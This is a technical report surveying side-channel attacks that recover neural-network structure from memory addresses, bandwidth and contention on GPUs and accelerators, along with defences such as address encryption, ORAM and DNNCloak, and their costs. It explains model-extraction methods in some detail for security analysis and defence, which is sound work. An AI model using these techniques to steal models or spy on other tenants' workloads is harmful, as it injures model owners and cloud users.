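DeepSniffer estimates layer sizes mainly from the ReLU steps. More than 98% of the reads in a ReLU kernel miss the cache, so almost all of its input crosses the connection to memory, where the attacker can measure it. The estimates were up to 98% accurate for most types of layer, but less accurate for the fully connected layers near the end. When more than one set of dimensions fits, as with AlexNet's second layer, DeepSniffer picks one at random.

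Even these approximate copies were useful for attacking the original. For the adversarial images described earlier, Hu and colleagues used four substitute models at a time and a ResNet-18 classifier as the victim, with 1,000 starting images from ten classes. The published paper gives the same overall result as the preprint and breaks it down:

| Substitute models | Success rate |
|---|---|
| A mixture of four designs | 14.6% |
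| VGG family | 18.1% |
| DenseNet family | 25.5% |
| Other members of the ResNet family | 43% |
| Structures extracted by DeepSniffer | 75.9% |

The headline comparison, from 14.6–25.5% to 75.9%, leaves out the fourth row. ResNets were among the most popular image classifiers at the time, so an attacker might well have guessed the right family without probing the hardware. That guess would have given a success rate of 43%, so the extracted structure's 75.9% is still a large gain.

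Another limitation is that Hu and colleagues used an Nvidia K40, a GPU from 2013, and read the times and volumes from its built-in performance counters instead of tapping the wires. They argue that bus snooping is cheap and well established, and that addresses are easier to capture than data because they travel at a lower frequency. Both points are reasonable, but the reported error rates come from cleaner measurements than a physical probe might provide.

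*Demystifying Arch-hints for Model Extraction* (2022) extends the idea to unified memory, in which the processor and GPU share one set of addresses and data moves between them when needed. That movement creates additional clues, such as how much data moves for each layer and how long that takes.

### A single answer, from inside the chip

Weerasena and Mishra later recovered one structure for AlexNet, where the 2018 attack had left 24 candidates. They also recovered a single, correct structure for each of LeNet, VGG-16 and YOLOv2. They attacked dataflow accelerators, in which small processing elements arranged in a grid pass values directly to one another. In one common type, each weight stays in its element until the chip has finished using it.

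AlexNet's second layer shows where the extra precision comes from. Their example accelerator has four rows of 12 elements. The attacker starts from the same equation, *R*² · *K* = 6,400, which allows filter widths of 2, 4, 5, 8, 10, 16, 20, 40 and 80 (leaving aside a width of 1). The next steps use counts from individual clock cycles:

1. In the first cycle, the chip loads 40 weights, or ten for each row of elements. This design only loads complete filter rows, so a filter no wider than ten must have a width that divides ten. That rules out 4 and 8.
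2. In the second cycle, each row of elements needs only two new input values, because neighbouring elements pass on the rest. A filter of width 5 fits twice into 12 elements, so it must have moved by one position, giving a stride of 1. A filter of width 2 fits six times, which would mean a stride of one third.
3. For widths of 10 and above, the two new values imply a stride of 2. The timing also shows that the output is 27 values wide before pooling. With a 10-by-10 filter, that would take 17.5 rows of padding, and the wider filters give fractions as well.

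Only the 5-by-5 filter is left. The 10-by-10 alternative, which neither sizes nor running times could exclude in 2018, fails at the third step.

The comparison with the 24 candidates is a little unfair because the two attackers watch different wires. Weerasena and Mishra count transfers inside the chip, between the accelerator's internal buffer and its processing elements. They suggest an attacker could do this with a malicious circuit added during manufacturing, with very fine probes, or by compromising the firmware and reading performance counters. The threat models in this report mostly rule out the first two. Their attacker also has to know the accelerator's design and how it assigns work to its processing elements.

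Off-chip traffic contributes less. It can reveal layer boundaries through the same read-after-write signal. It can also reveal pooling, because when a layer is pooled the chip writes fewer values to off-chip memory than to its internal buffer.

Weerasena and Mishra tested six accelerator configurations in a simulator and built two of the smaller ones, along with snooping circuits, on a programmable chip. They recovered the right structure every time. They note that the method doesn't directly apply to networks with sparse layers, where many weights are zero.

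### Transformers and newer hardware

All of these results concern image classifiers or object detectors built from convolutions. Today's language models are transformers, which consist mostly of large matrix multiplications. Mohammadi and colleagues still list attacks on transformers among the field's open questions, and the address-based attack they describe in detail is the one from 2018.

A transformer should be easier in one respect, because the sizes of a layer's input, weights and output determine its dimensions, with no equivalent of the 5-by-5 and 10-by-10 filters. Suppose a layer processes *T* pieces of text at once and turns *a* numbers for each piece into *b* numbers. Its input then has *T* · *a* values, its weights *a* · *b* and its output *T* · *b*. Multiplying the input size by the output size and dividing by the number of weights gives *T*², and *a* and *b* follow from *T*.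 If the input and output each have 4,096,000 values and there are 16,777,216 weights, *T* must be 1,000 and both *a* and *b* must be 4,096.

Other details would be harder to see. A transformer divides part of its work among several attention heads, but the number of heads is hard to infer because splitting a matrix into 16 or 32 heads doesn't change its size. When a model generates text for one user, each layer's output is only a few thousand numbers. A modern GPU may keep those in its cache, and then the read-after-write signal never reaches the memory connection. The weights are far too big for the cache, so the attacker would still see the GPU read them in order for every new piece of text.

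Tests in *CloakLM* suggest that the layout of today's models would help such an attacker. With ordinary serving software, more than 91% of the address ranges in Llama 3.1 and 95% of those in Qwen 3 mapped to continuous stretches of physical memory on an Nvidia L40S. Software also loads the layers in order and at regular intervals, so the addresses would reveal their order and approximate sizes. But the attacks in those tests used unencrypted data. In one, the attacker copied the GPU's memory and rearranged the pieces until the model gave the right output, which wouldn't work on ciphertext.

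Recent attacks on language models have mostly used channels other than memory addresses. *Energon* (2025) reports recovering the number of layers and attention heads in transformers from a GPU's power use and temperature. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026) targets the text of the user's prompt and the model's answer.

*OTRO* (2026) follows current practice in treating memory inside the GPU's package as trusted, since there is no exposed memory bus there to probe. Its attacker instead watches the host processor, where a program called a tokenizer looks up each piece of the user's prompt in a table. The attacker can reconstruct the prompt exactly from the addresses of those lookups.

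## How can memory addresses be hidden, and at what cost?

A chip can encrypt its data without help from the memory, but it needs that help to encrypt addresses. *Secure DIMM* (Shafiee, Balasubramonian and colleagues, 2018) points out that ordinary memory has no decryption logic, so it couldn't use an encrypted address.

A determined attacker can tap the wires that carry memory addresses. In *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (2019), Lee, Jung and colleagues put an interposer under a memory module in a working Intel machine. They recovered most of the secret data of a spell checker and an in-memory database from a single run of each, although Intel's SGX was encrypting the memory. Recording the addresses takes a quarter of the bandwidth needed to record the data, and a suitable signal analyser cost $6,500 a month to rent. The method relies on socketed memory, so it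 doesn't transfer directly to graphics cards, whose memory is usually soldered to the board.

### Scrambling the addresses once

The simplest defence is to scramble addresses with a secret, fixed rule so that neighbouring blocks end up far apart. This works with ordinary memory because a scrambled address is still a valid address.

A fixed scramble is weak because it always gives a block the same scrambled address. AlexNet's second layer writes an output of 43,264 bytes, or 676 blocks of 64 bytes. An attacker would see writes to 676 scattered locations, followed by reads from the same locations. This read-after-write dependency still shows where the third layer begins, and the number of locations still gives the size of the array. The attacker can also still identify the weights, because they are in locations that the chip reads but never writes. The scramble hides only the continuous address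 ranges. Che and Wang therefore conclude in *DNNCloak* (2022) that shuffling can't hide the read-after-write dependency.

### A fresh pad for every request

Counter mode solves the problem for addresses in the same way as it does for data. The chip numbers its requests and sends

address ⊕ AES(key, request number)

Suppose the chip asks for location 0110 twice, and the two pads are 1011 and 0010. The connection carries 1101 the first time and 0100 the second, so an observer can't tell that both requests were for the same location.

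Ordinary memory can't recover an address that is encrypted with a new pad for each request. Hardware at the memory end has to hold the key, count the requests and remove the pad, so the owner has to trust that hardware as well as the accelerator.

ObfusMem, a 2017 design, puts cryptographic circuits in the memory. The processor and memory establish a temporary session key and use it in counter mode to encrypt both the address and the command (read or write).

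Encrypting the command doesn't hide whether it is a read or a write, because data travels towards the memory in a write and away from it in a read. ObfusMem therefore accompanies every read with a dummy write and every write with a dummy read. Large memories also have several channels, each with its own wires, and the choice of channel reveals part of the address. ObfusMem hides that choice by sending dummy requests on idle channels.

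These measures slowed programs by 10.9% on average and 32.1% in the worst case. They used no extra memory capacity, and the dummy writes caused no additional writes in the memory itself. But ObfusMem's designers acknowledge that request timing remains exposed. Pairing each read with a write doesn't fill the gaps between requests, so the connection would still alternate between busy and quiet periods as the layers change. ObfusMem also relies on hash trees for integrity, which limits how well it scales to large memories, according to the preprint of *SecDDR* (2022).

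### InvisiMem

*InvisiMem* (Aga and Narayanasamy, 2017) also hides the timing and removes the need for hash trees. It uses stacked memory, which has several layers of memory cells on top of a layer of logic circuits. The vertical connections between the layers are almost impossible to probe without destroying the package. The owner trusts the logic layer, and the processor exchanges packets with it over an exposed connection.

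A patent on the design, *Trusted computing system with enhanced memory*, describes how a read works:

1. The processor encrypts the address and command with a fresh pad and adds a tag. It also adds 64 bytes of encrypted random data, so that the packet is as long as a write.
2. The logic layer checks the tag, decrypts the address and ignores the random data.
3. It fetches the requested block, which is already encrypted in the memory cells, and checks that block's own tag.
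4. It encrypts the block a second time, with another fresh pad, and sends it back.
5. The processor removes both layers of encryption.

The second encryption matters a lot for neural networks because their weights, and therefore the stored ciphertext, don't change between runs. If the memory returned that ciphertext without encrypting it again, an observer could recognise a block each time it crossed the connection and would hardly need its address.

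To hide timing, both ends send packets at a constant rate, with dummies whenever they have nothing real to send. The memory has to do this because its response times also leak information. For example, two consecutive reads from the same row of memory cells are faster than two from different rows.

The patent reports simulations of 22 standard processor programs, which separate the costs of each layer of protection. All the figures are averages compared with ordinary, unprotected memory:

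| Configuration | Change in running time | Extra energy |
|---|---|---|
| Stacked memory without protection | 4.02% faster | 24.98% |
| With data encryption | 2.58% slower | Not given |
| With address encryption as well | 5.55% slower | Not given |
| With data integrity and freshness as well | 10.81% slower | 34.38% |
| With constant-rate packets as well | 14.21% slower | 53.03% |

Address encryption adds only about three percentage points to the slowdown. The comparison slightly understates the slowdown of the protected versions because they use stacked memory, which is faster to begin with. The full design is roughly 19% slower than the same stacked memory without protection.

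An accelerator might slow down more than these programs did, because each 120-byte response packet carries only 64 bytes of data and the chip may already be reading weights as fast as the connection allows. The worst-affected program in the tests ran 52.65% slower even without constant-rate packets. Bigger packets would waste less bandwidth, and an accelerator could use them easily because it reads long continuous stretches of memory.

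### Why standard memory modules don't fit

InvisiMem's design depends on an unusual kind of memory. Servers mostly use modules that carry many separate chips and follow the DDR standard. Fakhrzadehgan, Ramrakhyani and colleagues explain in their paper *SecDDR* (2023) why the design doesn't carry over:

- The owner would have to trust the whole module, including the exposed wires between its chips.
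- DDR memory doesn't communicate in packets.
- The standard sets strict timings, which leave little room for encryption and checking.
- Common modules have no central chip that all the data passes through, so there is no obvious place for the cryptographic circuits.

Shafiee and colleagues add that stacked memory was expensive at the time and held only 4 GB per package. A server would probably use it as a cache in front of ordinary memory, and the addresses sent to that memory would still need protection. The processor maker would also have to trust the memory maker.

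Capacities have grown a lot since then. *BOLT* (Guo, Luo and colleagues, 2025) cites an accelerator with 256 GB of stacked memory. But these accelerators need address encryption least, because their memory is sealed in the processor's package. The small devices that need it most use mainly ordinary memory chips.

### Moving the data instead

Oblivious RAM (ORAM) works with ordinary, untrusted memory. An observer can still read every address, but ORAM moves data after each access so that the addresses reveal nothing about which block the program requested. Oded Goldreich and Rafail Ostrovsky introduced the idea, and most current versions for processors arrange the memory as a tree.

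*Revisiting Definitional Foundations of Oblivious RAM for Secure Processor Implementations* (Haider, Khan and van Dijk, 2017) illustrates Path ORAM, the best-known version of ORAM, with a small tree that has four levels and eight leaves, numbered 0 to 7. Each of the tree's 15 nodes is a bucket, which in a typical design holds four encrypted blocks. Some blocks are real, and the rest are dummies that look the same from outside.

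The trusted chip privately stores a position map, which assigns each real block to a leaf, and a small buffer called the stash, which holds blocks that are temporarily out of the tree. A block must always be either in the stash or on the path from the root to its assigned leaf.

Suppose the chip needs a block called *a*, which the map assigns to leaf 5:

| Step | Inside the chip | What an observer sees |
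|---|---|---|
| 1 | Looks up *a* and finds leaf 5 | Nothing |
| 2 | Decrypts 16 blocks and puts the real ones in the stash | Reads of the four buckets from the root to leaf 5 |
| 3 | Uses *a*, or changes it | Nothing |
| 4 | Assigns *a* to a new random leaf, say 2 | Nothing |
| 5 | Moves as many blocks as it can from the stash back to the path and fills the gaps with dummies | Writes to the same four buckets |

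The paths to leaves 5 and 2 share only the root, so *a* either goes into the root bucket or stays in the stash. The next time the chip needs *a*, it reads the path to leaf 2. The observer sees visits to leaf 5 and then leaf 2, which would look the same if the chip had requested two unrelated blocks. Reads and writes also look the same, because every access does both.

The memory only stores buckets and returns them on request. This requires no decryption or secret information, so even an attacker who had built the memory chip could not learn which block the program was using.

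### What ORAM costs

In the small tree, one request turns into 16 block reads and 16 block writes. Each doubling of the memory adds one level to the tree and eight transfers to each access. 16 GB of real data fills about 268 million blocks of 64 bytes. If half the slots in the tree hold dummies, the tree needs 27 levels and each access needs 216 transfers.

The position map makes this worse. For 16 GB of data the map takes up 2 GB, too big to keep on the chip. The usual solution is to put the map in a second, smaller ORAM, whose own map goes in a third. *Palermo* (Ye, Xia and colleagues, 2024) calculates that a single access to 16 GB then becomes 576 accesses with Path ORAM and 470 with Ring ORAM, a newer version that reads one block from each bucket instead of every block.

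ObfusMem reports that ORAM slowed programs by 946.1%, so they took more than ten times as long. The InvisiMem patent mentions hardware improvements that had reduced ORAM's overhead to about 4x relative to ordinary memory, but these required more complex hardware and more space. Estimates vary because the overhead depends on how often a program needs off-chip memory.

A language model constantly needs data from memory. With 470 times as much traffic, the 10-millisecond text-generation step from the first section would take 4.7 seconds, even if the memory connection were never idle.

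Ye and colleagues found that Ring ORAM used less than 30% of the available bandwidth because each step had to wait for earlier ones to finish. Their hardware overlaps steps that don't conflict, which raises the figure to 59%. It runs 2.2 times as fast as Ring ORAM, or 2.8 times as fast with prefetching, which fetches neighbouring blocks together. The remaining overhead is still large.

Shafiee and colleagues instead moved the shuffling into a trusted buffer chip on each memory module. The buffer chip runs the ORAM locally and sends little besides the requested blocks over the main connection. The memory chips and the wires between them and the buffer remain untrusted. In simulations of a 32 GB memory, the design ran 1.9 times as fast as an earlier optimised Path ORAM and was about 2.5 times as energy-efficient.

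Guo and colleagues cite a proof that the extra traffic needed to hide addresses must grow at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of records, which limits how much better engineering can help. They report that oblivious key-value stores, databases that look up a value by its name, can be more than 2,000 times slower than unprotected ones.

Their own design, BOLT, avoids the limit by dropping the assumption that the trusted side has only a small, fixed amount of private memory. BOLT treats the stacked memory inside an accelerator's package as private and uses it to track where each record is. Most of the data stays in ordinary host memory, where each request reads a whole group of records and then moves the data to new groups at random. On a programmable chip, BOLT answered queries up to 480 times faster than earlier oblivious stores. Much of this gain comes from trusting more memory,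 as ObfusMem and InvisiMem also do.

### A cheap special case

*OTRO* shows that ORAM can be practical for small tables that never change. A tree-based ORAM would stop the attack on the tokenizer described earlier, but it slowed the tokenizer about 19.3 times and made users wait on average 3.1 times as long for the first piece of the answer. An earlier attempt by another team slowed the tokenizer 53 to 369 times.

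OTRO uses an older method called square-root ORAM. It stores the table in a secretly shuffled order along with some dummy entries, and reads one entry for each lookup. It keeps entries it has already read in a stash. If the tokenizer needs one of them again, the program reads an unused dummy instead, so an observer never sees two reads from the same place. Once the stash is full, the program has to reshuffle the whole table, which takes a long time.

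Because the tokenizer's tables are read-only, OTRO can keep several shuffled copies and reshuffle the used ones in the background. It also lets the GPU process the first part of a long prompt while the tokenizer works on the next. With prompts of realistic length, the first piece of the answer arrived as quickly as without protection.

OTRO works because a prompt reads only a small part of the tables. It wouldn't suit weights, although they are also read-only, because an ordinary network reads all its weights in every run. A standard square-root ORAM with a million blocks needs reshuffling after 1,000 reads.

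### What ORAM leaves visible

If two programs make the same number of requests, ORAM guarantees that an observer can't tell their addresses apart. This guarantee doesn't extend to programs that make different numbers of requests, so *TENNOR* (2026) describes the number of operations as the one thing that an ORAM's access pattern reveals.

For a neural network, that number is informative. If each array crosses the connection once, AlexNet's second layer moves about 11,400 blocks and its third about 15,500. Path ORAM multiplies both numbers by roughly the same factor, so someone who knows the factor can divide by it to recover each layer's traffic volume. Path ORAM hides the read-after-write signal, but pauses in the traffic may still show where one layer ends.

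Haider and colleagues use a deliberately absurd design to show that the standard definition permits a complete leak. The design leaves a program's access pattern unhidden, converts the pattern into a unique number, and adds dummy accesses until the total equals that number. It satisfies the definition because the definition only compares patterns of equal length, and here no two patterns have the same length. Yet an observer can recover the whole pattern from its length.

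The address wires can leak the addresses, the time of each access and the program's total running time. ORAM hides only the addresses. Ye and colleagues also send requests at a constant rate, adding dummy requests when the program has none, which hides the individual access times. But Haider and colleagues point out that a constant rate shifts the leak to the total running time, because a program with more work still takes longer to finish.

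### Lighter protection for neural networks

Full ORAM hides every address, which may be more than the owner of a neural network needs. Che and Wang argue that an attacker who wants the model's structure relies on only four clues: the read-after-write dependency, the amount of memory each layer touches, the rate of accesses and the location of the weights. In their tests, convolution layers made about 95 accesses per millisecond and pooling layers about 32.

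Che and Wang criticise two earlier lightweight schemes. One shuffles addresses, which leaves the dependency visible and needs a mapping table too big for the chip. The other, NeurObfuscator, rewrites the model in software so that its layers look different but its answers stay the same. Che and Wang object that an attacker can steal the rewritten model, which works just as well. The objection is fair if the owner fears copying, but NeurObfuscator may still help an owner who mainly wants to keep the original design secret.

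DNNCloak scrambles the locations of the weights in a fixed way and uses a separate measure to hide each of the other three clues. It splits layers into a random number of smaller ones, which creates false layer boundaries. It keeps a random share of each layer's output on the chip, so the output looks smaller than it is. It also adds dummy accesses to pooling layers until they appear to use memory as heavily as convolution layers.

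To measure the effect of splitting, Che and Wang counted the structures that an attacker would have to consider for AlexNet and retrained the network with the extra layers:

| Average number of pieces per layer | Candidate structures | Accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| No splitting | 24 | 57.30% |
| 8 | 553 million | 43.56% |
| 16 | 89 billion | 11.56% |
| 32 | 13 trillion | 0.91% |

The images came from 100 classes, so the last result is no better than guessing. An attacker who assumed the visible layers were accurate would get a useless model.

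Che and Wang report that DNNCloak takes 0.86 times as long to access memory as an unprotected model. But that version also removes the smallest 40% of the weights, which would speed up an unprotected model too. It also shuffles the weights within each filter and encrypts the record of their order, instead of encrypting the weights themselves. Without these changes, memory access takes 1.26 times as long as the baseline, which is a better measure of the overhead of hiding the structure. This overhead is still far lower than ORAM's.

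The security evidence is weaker. The large numbers in the table apply only if an attacker can't tell real layer boundaries from false ones, but DNNCloak may reveal which are real. The pieces of a split layer use the same weights, which the chip loads once and keeps. A fixed scramble of the addresses doesn't hide that the chip is reading locations it has never written, so a burst of such reads from new locations would suggest that a real layer has begun. Che and Wang did not test their scheme against an attacker who looks for such bursts.

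## What does bandwidth reveal when data and addresses are both encrypted?

When a chip encrypts both data and addresses, an observer can still see how many bytes cross the connection and when. Banerjee and colleagues (2021) tested whether this is enough to recover a model's structure. On three simple image classifiers, they found every layer boundary and correctly identified every layer's type. On three deeper networks, between 28% and 67% of the boundaries they detected were false.

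### What the attacker can do beforehand

The threat model assumes a TEE, similar to Intel's SGX, that encrypts and authenticates data and also encrypts addresses. The attacker may control the hypervisor, share the NPU as another customer or have physical access to the machine, but can measure only bandwidth.

Banerjee and colleagues also assume that the model's owner uses the fastest tile size for each layer, and that the attacker can run all possible layers in advance on the same kind of accelerator and record their traffic. Both assumptions help the attacker, and both are reasonable, since compilers look for fast tilings anyway and many accelerators are easy to buy or rent. But because the attack compares a recording with a library of known layers, it can't identify a layer that isn't in the library.

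The paper cites ObfusMem and InvisiMem as examples of address encryption. The full version of InvisiMem also sends packets at a constant rate, so someone probing the wires couldn't tell busy periods from quiet ones. A hypervisor might still be able to, because a counter in the engine that issues the chip's memory requests would count the real requests before the hardware adds dummies.

### Why layers have different traffic

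A layer's bandwidth depends heavily on how much computing it does with each weight. A convolution layer uses each weight once for every position in its output grid. A convolution layer with a large output therefore keeps the chip busy for a long time with few weights, and the connection to memory is mostly idle.

The second and third layers of AlexNet are a good example. The prototype in *SESAME*, an earlier preprint by Banerjee and colleagues, had 256 multiplication units running at 100 MHz. If each unit completes one multiplication per clock cycle and each one-byte weight crosses the connection once, the numbers are:

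| | Second layer | Third layer |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 614,400 | 884,736 |
| Positions in the output grid | 27 × 27 = 729 | 13 × 13 = 169 |
| Multiplications | 448 million | 150 million |
| Running time | 17.5 ms | 5.8 ms |
| Average bandwidth for weights | 35 MB/s | 151 MB/s |

The third layer needs more than four times the bandwidth of the second. A fully connected layer needs even more because it uses each weight only once per input. Keeping all 256 units busy would take 25.6 GB/s, far more than this board could supply, so the connection would run at full speed until the layer finished.

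Bandwidth also reveals how a layer is split into tiles, because each tile arrives in a burst. The size of the bursts depends on the tile size, and the number of bursts is the number of tiles. Banerjee and colleagues could count 32 bursts in the fifth layer of VGG-16. Multiplying the number of bursts by the bytes in each gives the amount of data the layer loads.

How easily an attacker can spot a boundary depends on how the layers on either side of it differ:

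- If the tile sizes differ, the bursts change size at the boundary. Banerjee and colleagues call these boundaries easy.
- If the tiles have the same size but their number differs, the bursts look alike and only the length of the layer changes. This can happen when two layers have the same filter size but different numbers of grids.
- If the layers are identical, the same pattern simply repeats. This is common in deep ResNets.

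### Counting bytes on a small accelerator

Banerjee and colleagues ran VTA, an open-source accelerator design, at 100 MHz on a Xilinx Pynq-Z1, a small board with a programmable chip. They added a counter to the engine that moves data in and out of the accelerator, and the software driver read it every 4 microseconds, or every 400 clock cycles. By the estimates above, the driver would take about 4,400 readings during AlexNet's second layer and about 1,500 during its third.

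The counter recorded only reads. Banerjee and colleagues considered this sufficient because the chip never writes the weights back. They also connected the accelerator through the processor's last-level cache instead of directly to memory. They report that the traffic looked similar but don't show those recordings.

The six networks were AlexNet, VGG-11, VGG-16, ResNet-18, ResNet-34 and ResNet-50. *SESAME*, which used the same six, reports that the weights were 8-bit and that each network ran fifty times. The median trace was the same every time, so noise wasn't much of a problem on this board. Traces from a busy server would probably be less regular.

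### Finding the boundaries

The attacker first has to split the trace into layers. Banerjee and colleagues moved a short window along the trace and calculated the total, median, peak and spread of the bandwidth at each position. They also applied a wavelet transform, which separates fast changes from slow ones while preserving their timing.

The attacker then uses a method from text analysis called a bag of words, which describes a passage by how often each word occurs and ignores the order. Here the words are features of the traffic. The attacker groups similar windows and marks the places where the traffic pattern changes as candidate boundaries. The attacker then compares the time between candidates with the running times of known layers and discards those that don't fit.

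Precision and recall measure how well the attacker detects boundaries. Precision is the share of detected boundaries that are real, and recall is the share of real boundaries that the attacker detects. Accuracy would be misleading because boundaries are rare. In a one-second recording with 52 boundaries, a detector that never reported any would still classify about 99.98% of the readings correctly.

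The paper reports a recall of 1 for all six networks, so dividing the number of real boundaries by the precision gives the number detected:

| Network | Real boundaries | Precision | Detected | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 4 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| VGG-11 | 6 | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| VGG-16 | 11 | 1 | 11 | 0 |
| ResNet-18 | 23 | 0.64 | About 36 | About 13 |
| ResNet-34 | 36 | 0.72 | 50 | 14 |
| ResNet-50 | 52 | 0.33 | About 158 | About 106 |

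*SESAME* reports these scores at the point where the detector had found every boundary, however many false ones it had also reported. This choice guarantees a recall of 1, so only the precision shows how well the detector performed.

For ResNet-50, the attacker would have a recording with about 158 detected boundaries and would have to work out which ones to ignore. There are about 10⁴² ways to choose 52 boundaries from 158. Most of these choices would make no sense as a network, and an attacker who suspected a ResNet could look for its repeated blocks. The running times of known layers won't help much more, because the detector has already used them to remove false boundaries.

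The paper also gives results for a stricter setting that finds only as many boundaries as there are easy ones, but this doesn't solve the problem. For ResNet-50, it finds 50 of 52 boundaries, and the precision is still 0.33. For ResNet-34, it finds 24 of 36 with a precision of 0.66, slightly worse than when the detector finds all 36.

Banerjee and colleagues attribute the poor precision to the window size. Some ResNet layers are so short that a window covers more than one, and the team left finding a better size to future work. The result may therefore be due more to this detector than to a lack of information in the traffic.

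The paper's text also says the attack detected 73.9% of the boundaries across the six networks. This matches neither a recall of 1 nor the stricter setting, which would find 112 of the 132 boundaries (84.8%). The paper doesn't explain where the number comes from.

A more serious problem is that the two papers report identical boundary results but describe different detectors. In the 2021 paper, the attacker sees only reads and finds candidate boundaries by grouping windows. In *SESAME*, the counter also records writes, and the candidates are the points where a write ends. Those points are a strong clue because a layer finishes by writing its output. If the published figures come from the *SESAME* detector, an attacker who could count only reads might do worse.

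### Identifying each layer

The second step is to match each piece of the trace with a known layer. Banerjee and colleagues compared three classifiers: a support vector machine (SVM), which separates classes by drawing boundaries between them; a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a basic neural network; and a convolutional neural network (CNN). The SVM and MLP received one summary of each layer, while the CNN received a sequence of measurements. They also report the accuracy of a baseline classifier that uses only each layer's running time.

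All four methods identified every layer of AlexNet and VGG-11. The results for the other networks, including the wavelet measurements where they apply, were:

| Classifier | VGG-16 | ResNet-18 | ResNet-34 | ResNet-50 | All six networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running time only | 95.8% | 89.6% | 85.1% | 82.4% | 82.6% |
| SVM | 100% | 100% | 100% | 81.1% | 92.7% |
| MLP | 100% | 100% | 100% | 86.8% | 94.9% |
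| CNN | 100% | 100% | 100% | 87.7% | 95.3% |

The headline result is an increase from 82.6% to 95.3%, but the baseline, which uses running time, looks too low. Weighting each network by its number of layers reproduces the published figures for the three bandwidth classifiers (92.7%, 94.9% and 95.3%), but gives 87.1% for running time. The paper's text has a third figure for running time, 84%. With 87.1% as the baseline, bandwidth seems to add about eight percentage points rather than nearly thirteen.

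The gain also depends on the network. For AlexNet and VGG-11, the bandwidth trace adds nothing once the attacker knows the layer boundaries, because every layer has a distinctive running time. The gain is largest for ResNet-34, where an attacker using running time alone misidentifies about one layer in seven and all three bandwidth classifiers identify every layer correctly. For ResNet-50, the CNN correctly identifies only about three more of the 53 layers than running time alone does, and the SVM does slightly worse than running time.

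All these figures are for an attacker who already knows every boundary. Banerjee and colleagues did not run the classifiers on the pieces their detector produced. This makes no difference for the 24 layers of AlexNet and the two VGG networks, because the detector made no mistakes there and the two steps would work together. For ResNet-50, the classifiers would have to classify about three pieces per layer, and nobody knows how accurate they would be.

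Even the 24 layers don't cover three complete networks. AlexNet has five convolution layers followed by three fully connected ones, but four boundaries separate only five layers, so the attacker would still have to work out the rest.

The paper also doesn't report how many kinds of layer the classifiers had to choose from. Different layers can have nearly the same traffic, like the 5-by-5 and 10-by-10 versions of AlexNet's second layer in the section on readable addresses. A classifier could confuse those two only if both were among its choices, so having few choices would make the task look easier than it is.

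### What the attack did not recover

Banerjee and colleagues present bandwidth measurement as the start of the model-copying attack described in the first section. They cite earlier work for the copying stage and did not recover weights, train a copy or make adversarial images themselves. Hu and colleagues did make adversarial images, but they used structures extracted with the help of readable addresses, so their results don't show how useful a structure recovered from bandwidth would be.

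The experiment also had no hypervisor. The researchers built a counter into the accelerator and treated its readings as what a malicious cloud provider would see. This is a fair substitute if the provider has an equally fast counter for each customer.

### Can another customer measure the same thing?

A customer sharing the NPU with the victim might not need a counter if drops in the customer's own bandwidth reveal the victim's traffic. This would be a bigger threat than a malicious provider, because any customer could try it. Banerjee and colleagues argue that this is possible but did not test it.

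*Timing channel protection for a shared memory controller* (Wang, Ferraiuolo and Suh, 2014) showed that programs sharing a memory controller, the circuit that schedules requests to memory, can learn about each other from interference. *Memory Bandwidth Reservation in the Cloud to Avoid Information Leakage* (Gundu, Sreekumar and colleagues, 2014) describes three places where one program's request may have to wait for another's: the bank of memory cells that holds the data, the wires that carry addresses and commands, and the wires that carry the data. An attacker who times these delays can estimate how active the other program is.

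Gundu and colleagues illustrate the danger with an attack on RSA encryption described by Wang and colleagues. An attacker can arrange memory so that the number of accesses during decryption depends on the number of ones in the secret key, then measure the victim's traffic to narrow the search for the key.

Knowing that a 1,024-bit key contains 512 ones makes the search for it only about 40 times shorter, which is no real help with a key of that length. Contention gives an attacker approximate totals, which are more useful for recognising a layer from a list of known layers than for finding a key, where every bit matters.

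Contention also measures bandwidth less directly than a counter does. Two requests to the same bank delay each other more than two requests to different banks, so the attacker's slowdown depends partly on where the victim's data is stored. The attacker's requests also compete with the victim's and change the timing that the attacker is trying to measure.

Recent work on GPUs suggests that these differences matter. The attack by Song and colleagues, described in the first section, times reads from host memory while a victim uses another GPU in the same server. One victim was a language model that kept some of its weights in host memory. About 8 GB/s of weights flowed to its GPU, and about 1 GB/s of other data flowed back.

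The attacker's reads were delayed mainly by data moving to host memory, which was the smaller flow. In controlled tests, this traffic changed the attacker's read time by up to 83 nanoseconds, while data moving towards the GPU changed it by at most 3. The attacker could therefore barely detect the loading of weights, which is the traffic that Banerjee and colleagues counted.

The attacker also took far fewer measurements. In a test where two cooperating programs sent each other signals, the probe took about 800 readings a second when the sender was idle and about 340 when it was active. At the slower rate, AlexNet's second layer would get six readings on the small accelerator and its third layer would get two. Those might be enough to notice a change between the layers, but not to count tiles.

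The delay also depends on whether the attacker and victim share a memory controller. The attacker's reads usually took 845 nanoseconds. They took 336 nanoseconds longer when the victim used the same controller, but differed by only 0.3 nanoseconds when the victim used another controller in the same server.

The attack that Banerjee and colleagues proposed could still work. Two customers on one NPU would share its connection to memory much more directly than two GPUs share a server's host memory, and their weight loads might well slow each other down. But the GPU results show that one customer can't assume its own delays will reproduce another's bandwidth trace.

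*PAGE404* avoids this problem by measuring something else. It attacks Nvidia's GH200, which combines a processor and a GPU that can use each other's memory. The GPU counts how often it accesses each region of the processor's memory. After 256 accesses to a region, it signals the driver to move the data into the GPU's own memory, 64 KB at a time.

The attacker repeatedly triggers moves of its own data and times each one. After triggering a move, it can usually make another 20 to 30 accesses before the data moves. The wait is longer if the driver is busy with another customer's requests, even when the two have separate GPU partitions. The attacker can take up to about 17,000 measurements a second, and a classifier trained on earlier recordings can use them to recognise which language model the other customer is running.

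The delays come mostly from the driver's queues and locks, with very little from the connection itself. *PAGE404* is therefore good evidence that customers on a recent accelerator can identify each other's models, but it doesn't test bandwidth as a side channel.

### Larger models and newer accelerators

As of late 2026, no independent team appears to have repeated the 2021 attack, either on the original six networks or on larger ones. The same four researchers returned to the subject in *Obsidian* (Banerjee, Ramrakhyani et al., 2024). *Obsidian* again assumes an attacker who can measure bandwidth, but its aim is to make the defence faster.

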